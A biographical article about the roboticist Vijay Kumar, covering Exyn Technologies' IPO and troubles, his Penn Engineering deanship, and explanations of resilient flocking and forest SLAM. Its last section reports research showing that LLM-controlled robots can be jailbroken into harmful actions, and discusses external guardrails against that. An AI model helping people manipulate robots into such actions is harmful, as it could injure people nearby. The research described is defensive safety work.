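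Exyn's first market was mining, where surveyors used to measure dangerous underground cavities by pushing in a sensor on a long pole. Its first customer, a gold mine in Bulgaria, could send in a robot instead. BMW later used the system to keep maps of its factory floors up to date. In GRASP Lab's *Exyn Technologies goes public with a robot that maps where humans can't* (2026), chief operating officer Ben Williams put use at more than 1,500 autonomous missions a month. Exyn Technologies gives investors a figure of "1,000+". Either number is good evidence that the research works outside the laboratory.

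The business has done less well. Exyn had sales of $5.8 million in 2025, up about 4 percent from the year before, and lost over $12 million in both years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Philly robot maker is now a publicly traded company* (2026). Its staff had peaked at 70 before layoffs and stood at about 45. In December 2025 the company borrowed $600,000 at 38.5 percent interest, and in the spring it repeatedly had to postpone the due date of a $3.5 million bank loan.

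In May 2026 Exyn went public on the Nasdaq. It sold 2.5 million units at $7.75 each and raised about $19.4 million before expenses, according to Exyn Technologies' *Exyn Announces Closing of its Initial Public Offering* (2026). Each unit was a share plus a warrant to buy another. Kumar owned 312,400 shares. He sold none, but his stake fell from 7.9 to 4.1 percent because the company issued new shares to the public and to lenders whose loans converted into stock. His shares were worth about $2.4 million at the offering price and about $625,000 three months later, when the stock was at $2.

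The prospectus does not list him among the company's officers or directors, so he had no formal part in running it by then. Plaksha University's *Dr. Vijay Kumar* lists him as an adviser to the forest-mapping company Treeswift and a board member of the chip maker O2Micro and of WeRobotics, a nonprofit that promotes local use of drones in poorer countries.

Exyn's chief executive, Brandon Torres Declet, resigned on August 19, 2026. An internal investigation had found $287,000 in unauthorized personal spending on a company credit card, according to a company filing described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CEO of robot tech company Exyn is out after unauthorized credit card* (2026). The company also acknowledged serious weaknesses in how it tracked inventory, recorded expenses and reported its bank loan. Exyn has told investors that its auditor included a going-concern note in the accounts,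 meaning the company might not be able to stay in business.

Williams became interim chief executive. MyChesCo's *Exyn Names Interim CEO as Defense Strategy Accelerates* described Exyn as expanding its military work, including aircraft inspection for the US Air Force. Some Exyn employees had at first been wary of military work, although DARPA was one of the company's early funders. DARPA had also funded the walking machine on which Kumar began his career.

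## Dean of Penn Engineering, 2015 to 2026

Kumar became dean on July 1, 2015. He succeeded Eduardo Glandt, who had run the school for 17 years and left it larger and with several new buildings, according to Penn's announcement of the appointment. Kumar had already held four administrative posts at the school.

A dean at the University of Pennsylvania has limited formal power. Under the university's statutes, the trustees appoint professors on the recommendation of the faculty, the president and the provost, who oversees academic programs. The president appoints department chairs on the dean's recommendation. Each school's faculty sets its own admissions criteria and degree requirements. The dean presides at faculty meetings, signs diplomas and represents the faculty to the provost.

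According to the University of Pennsylvania's *RCM at Penn*, every school at Penn has managed its own revenue and spending since 1974 and paid a share of the cost of central administration. A dean who brings in gifts or tuition can therefore strongly influence which fields grow and which buildings go up. Professors deserve much of the credit for designing the new degrees that Penn attributes to Kumar, but he probably had a more direct role in the hiring and construction.

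### Hiring and building

Kumar's first strategic plan, Penn Engineering 2020, was largely a plan to hire. According to *Thirty Faculty Join University of Pennsylvania’s School of Engineering and Applied Science* (Lerner, 2017), the school wanted to increase its faculty by 33 percent, to 150, by the end of the decade, which implies that it started with about 113. Thirty people joined in the first two years, most of them in the plan's three priority areas of health, data science and energy. Lerner lists robotics, Kumar's own field, as a research area for only three of the thirty.

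Penn later counted 44 new tenure-track faculty from 2015 to 2020. If both counts are right, hiring slowed considerably after 2017. The counts are not quite comparable, because the thirty included Vanessa Chan, a practice professor, a post outside the tenure system.

In November 2019 the alumnus Harlan Stone committed $25 million to a new data science building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn gets another huge gift* (2019). Penn's law school had received $125 million that same month, which suggests how far engineering trailed in fundraising. Penn dedicated the building in the fall of 2024 as Amy Gutmann Hall, after the president who had appointed Kumar, and planned to open it in January 2025. It has six stories, 116,000 square feet, and a structure of mass timber, which consists of large panels and beams made from smaller pieces of wood. Three floors are for teaching and student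 work, and the upper floors hold research centers. Kumar said at the ceremony that the revolution in AI and data science would "leave very few disciplines untouched", according to Penn Today.

Penn Engineering shares the Vagelos Laboratory for Energy Science and Technology with the School of Arts and Sciences. Roy and Diana Vagelos gave a total of $70 million toward the $173 million building, or about 40 percent of the cost, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn trustees approve design for new Vagelos Laboratory* (2020). The laboratory also houses an undergraduate program in which students study energy and earn two degrees, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Vagelos Laboratory for Energy Science and Technology Opens*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Vagelos Lab Dedication* (2024) dates the ceremony to December 12, 2024, slightly later than the fall opening planned four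 years earlier.

Kumar told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2019) that energy research at Penn had focused on policy until then. He wanted the new laboratory to work on the science and technology of energy, including ways to scale up energy systems from single buildings to city blocks and eventually whole cities. He also expected researchers to use nanotechnology to make catalysts for turning chemicals into plastics sustainably.

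Penn Engineering and Penn's medical school jointly opened the Penn Center for Health, Devices, and Technology in 2017. The center was busy during the COVID-19 pandemic, when engineering students also made protective equipment for medical staff and faculty converted hundreds of courses for remote teaching.

In June 2020, after police killings of Black Americans and the protests that followed, Kumar created the post of associate dean for diversity, equity and inclusion. He appointed Camillo Jose Taylor, a computer scientist, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Engineering names Camillo Jose Taylor first-ever dean for diversity, equity, inclusion* (2020). Taylor was to widen faculty recruitment and make the school more welcoming. He later became Kumar's adviser on "community and culture". Penn was under federal scrutiny by the mid-2020s, which may have influenced the change of title.

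### Reappointment in 2021

Gutmann and her provost, Wendell Pritchett, announced in late May 2021 that they would recommend Kumar for a second term, to June 30, 2027. A review committee led by Erika James, dean of the Wharton School, had met five times over three months. It interviewed Kumar, held open meetings for faculty, staff and students, and examined the school's budget, enrollment and employment data, according to Penn Today. The review was substantive, but the public learned of it through a letter from Gutmann and Pritchett, who supported his reappointment. They called the school's response to the pandemic "nothing short of heroic" and mentioned no weaknesses.

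*Vijay Kumar Reappointed Dean of Penn Engineering* (Lerner, 2021) lists the online Master of Computer and Information Technology among the achievements of his first term. An online degree suits the way Penn budgets because it can bring in tuition from students who do not need classroom space on a crowded campus. The school later expanded its online teaching under the name Penn Engineering Online.

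For his second term, Kumar promised to keep promoting diversity and inclusion, build design studios for students and improve online learning, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn reappoints Vijay Kumar as Engineering Dean through June 2027*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had elected him a member that spring.

The school also started an undergraduate degree in artificial intelligence, which Penn calls the first in the Ivy League. Older programs have since added AI. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Engineering School revamps digital media design degree, adds AI requirements* (2026) reported that the redesigned program would keep most of its curriculum while teaching students more about AI and immersive media.

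### Penn Engineering 2030

Penn Engineering's second strategic plan covered 2021 to 2025. The school began work on the third, Penn Engineering 2030, in early 2025 and launched it that September. It has four parts, on education, research, community and organization, with five goals in each. Twenty goals are a lot for five years, and many are broad enough that it will be hard to say whether the school has met them.

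*A Strategic Plan to Accelerate Impact, Foster Innovation and Strengthen Community* reports the weaknesses that Penn Engineering identified in a self-study: reliance on federal funding, a small faculty and dependence on graduate students from abroad. A change in federal policy could both cut the school's grants and make it harder for those students to get visas. The school still considered its faculty too small after a decade in which Kumar had made hiring a priority.

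"Uncertainty rewards those who can pivot," Kumar said in Penn Engineering magazine's *The Path Forward*, where he described the moment as an invitation to innovate and not a threat. The plan itself is more cautious. It calls for financial reserves, new sources of income and a review of academic programs from first principles, with departments phasing out those that are outdated or duplicate others.

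Gifts and industry are supposed to reduce the school's dependence on the government. Kumar wrote in *From the Dean* that donors already provide roughly half the money for each new undertaking. The new Futures Fund will pay for early, risky research in human health, sustainable infrastructure and "physical intelligence", a term for machines that can sense and act in the physical world. Health and energy were also priorities in the 2020 plan, so the main addition is physical intelligence, which is close to Kumar's own field of robotics. Companies and donors can help such projects start, but the school hopes that many of them will then win large outside grants. If those grants are federal, the school will still depend on the government.

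By May 2026 the school had started master's degrees in energy and sustainability and in software systems and cybersecurity, according to Penn Engineering (2026). It had opened a central office to work with companies and was revising the terms for licensing inventions from research those companies funded. It was also trying to shorten doctoral programs and was turning the Master of Computer and Information Technology into a Master of Applied Science in Computer Science. These changes are mostly new, and it is too early to judge them by their results.

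### The extension to 2029

On November 5, 2026, Penn announced that Kumar would stay on as dean until June 30, 2029, subject to approval by the trustees, who alone can appoint a dean under the university's statutes. Arun Kumar (2026) reported the terms in *Vijay Kumar’s appointment as Penn engineering dean extended* for The American Bazaar, an Indian American news site.

The timing makes sense for Penn because President Larry Jameson will step down in June 2027, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026), the month Kumar's second term was due to end. The extension lets Jameson's successor wait before looking for an engineering dean. Kumar would leave after 14 years as dean, three fewer than Glandt.

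In its announcement explaining why it was keeping Kumar, Penn said that the faculty had grown by more than 40 percent under him, that he had secured over $400 million in philanthropic commitments, and that annual fundraising had more than tripled in a decade. These figures are plausible but incomplete, and all of them come from his employer.

Growth of 40 percent from about 113 would bring the faculty to at least 158 people, somewhat above the school's 2020 target of 150. If the 44 tenure-track appointments made by 2020 were all additional positions, the faculty had reached 157 by then and has hardly grown since. More likely, some of the 44 replaced people who had left, so the faculty grew more slowly in the first five years and continued to grow afterwards. Penn's published totals do not show which happened.

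The amount raised is also hard to determine. The $400 million is in commitments, which donors may take years to pay. It averages about $35 million a year over a little more than 11 years. In 2024 Kumar called Stone's $25 million the largest gift in Penn Engineering's history, although the Vagelos gifts to the energy laboratory were nearly three times as large. He presumably excluded those because another school shares the building. It makes a considerable difference whether the $400 million excludes them too.

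The 2030 plan gives separate figures for the years since 2020–21. Enrollment rose by 40 percent, but that includes online students, so it is a poor measure of how many more students were on campus. The plan also reports a 35 percent rise in "research productivity" but doesn't define the term, which could mean grant money, papers or something else.

### Research while dean

Kumar kept up his research throughout. He still has appointments in three departments, according to Penn Engineering's *School Leadership*, and GRASP Lab's page on him lists well over a hundred papers from his years as dean. The job does limit his advising, and the same page includes a notice to robotics master's students that he cannot take on new advisees.

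The robots in the papers range from microscopic ones that break up bacterial films to quadrotors that join together in midair or count fruit in orchards. Kumar also returned to legged robots, with a paper on four-legged machines exploring a mine tunnel.

In his earlier work on formation control, Kumar studied how small errors pass from robot to robot. Later papers such as *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams* and *Dense R-Robust Formations on Lattices* deal with teams in which some robots may be broken or hostile. Suppose five robots are trying to agree on a speed by averaging what they hear from each other. Four start at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 meters per second, and the fifth is faulty and reports 10. A plain average gives 2.92, more than twice the starting speed of the fastest working robot.

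A common remedy is for each robot to ignore the highest value above its own and the lowest value below its own before it averages. In this example, the four good robots move to between 1.15 and 1.2 in a single step. The method needs a well-connected team, because a robot with only one or two neighbors would throw away most of its information. Engineers measure this with a number called *r*. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots within it, at least one group contains a robot with *r* or more neighbors outside that group. To be safe against *F* faulty robots, it is enough that

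*r* ≥ 2*F* + 1

Five robots that can all receive each other's messages have *r* = 3, just enough to tolerate one bad member. But the robots must stay close enough to communicate with many others, which limits how far the team can spread out.

### Mapping forests from the air

At the time of Kumar's TED talk, his teams of flying robots depended on motion-capture cameras in a laboratory. *Large-Scale Autonomous Flight With Real-Time Semantic SLAM Under Dense Forest Canopy* (2021), which GRASP Lab lists among his journal papers, describes work done in a forest, far from such a laboratory. Dense branches weaken satellite signals, so an aircraft below them has to work out its position from its own sensors.

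SLAM stands for simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a robot uses the same measurements to draw a map and to locate itself on it. "Semantic" means the software recognizes objects instead of just storing points in space. In a forest, the obvious objects are tree trunks, which stay put while the leaves move in the wind.

The basic geometry is easy to see from above. Let **x** be the aircraft's position, θ its heading, and **z** the position of a trunk as measured from the aircraft. The trunk's place on the map is then

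**p** = **x** + *R*(θ)**z**

where *R*(θ) rotates the measurement to line up with the map. If the software knows **x** and θ, it can add a new trunk. If the trunk is already on the map, the software can use the equation in reverse to help find the aircraft. Each trunk provides two equations, one for each direction on the map, while the aircraft's position and heading make three unknowns. So the software needs at least two known trunks, and more will help to average out errors in the measurements.

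Heading errors are especially troublesome. An aircraft that misjudges its heading by one degree will be 1.7 meters to the side of its planned line after 100 meters. Among closely spaced trees, that can be enough for it to mistake one trunk for the next, which makes its later position estimates wrong too. If the aircraft returns to trunks it mapped earlier and recognizes them correctly, it can measure its drift and correct the map.

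A map of objects is also much smaller than a map of points. At four bytes a number, two coordinates and a diameter for each of 1,000 trunks take up about 12 kilobytes. A laser scanner that measures a million points a second, like the one Exyn sells, produces about 12 megabytes every second. Small maps are easier for robots to share by radio, and Kumar's later paper *SlideSLAM* presents a lightweight mapping system for robot teams with no central computer. Such teams are closer to the leaderless ones he had described in his TED talk. Trunk positions and diameters are also useful to foresters, which helps explain why he advises Treeswift.

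### Robots controlled by language models

Many of Kumar's newest papers involve large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots. The operator of an LLM-controlled robot can describe a task in ordinary words instead of supplying waypoints, as the minimum-snap planner required, and the model produces a plan or commands. Kumar has coauthored papers on using these models with air and ground robots in the field, and on training models small enough to run on the robot itself. A robot in a forest or a mine often has no connection to a larger model in a data center.

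Kumar studied the dangers of this approach with George Pappas, his partner in the earlier formation work, and Hamed Hassani, who joined the faculty in the expansion of 2015 to 2017. Their paper with other colleagues, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, showed that people could make such robots act harmfully.

They followed it with *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), published in an IEEE robotics journal. A guardrail is a safeguard outside the language model that can stop an unsafe plan before the robot carries it out. Chatbot makers mostly train their models to refuse requests for harmful text, but the danger of a physical action depends on where the robot is and who is nearby. For example, a robot parked in front of a door is usually harmless, but it becomes dangerous when people need to get out. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, also on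 Kumar's list, addresses this problem.

A guardrail has to allow harmless plans as well as stop harmful ones, since one that blocked everything would be safe but useless. Suppose one instruction in a thousand is harmful, and a guardrail blocks 98 percent of the harmful plans but also 2 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 instructions, it would stop 98 of the 100 harmful ones, and the two it missed could still hurt someone. It would also stop 1,998 harmless ones, about twenty false alarms for each real danger, and an operator might well be tempted to switch it off.
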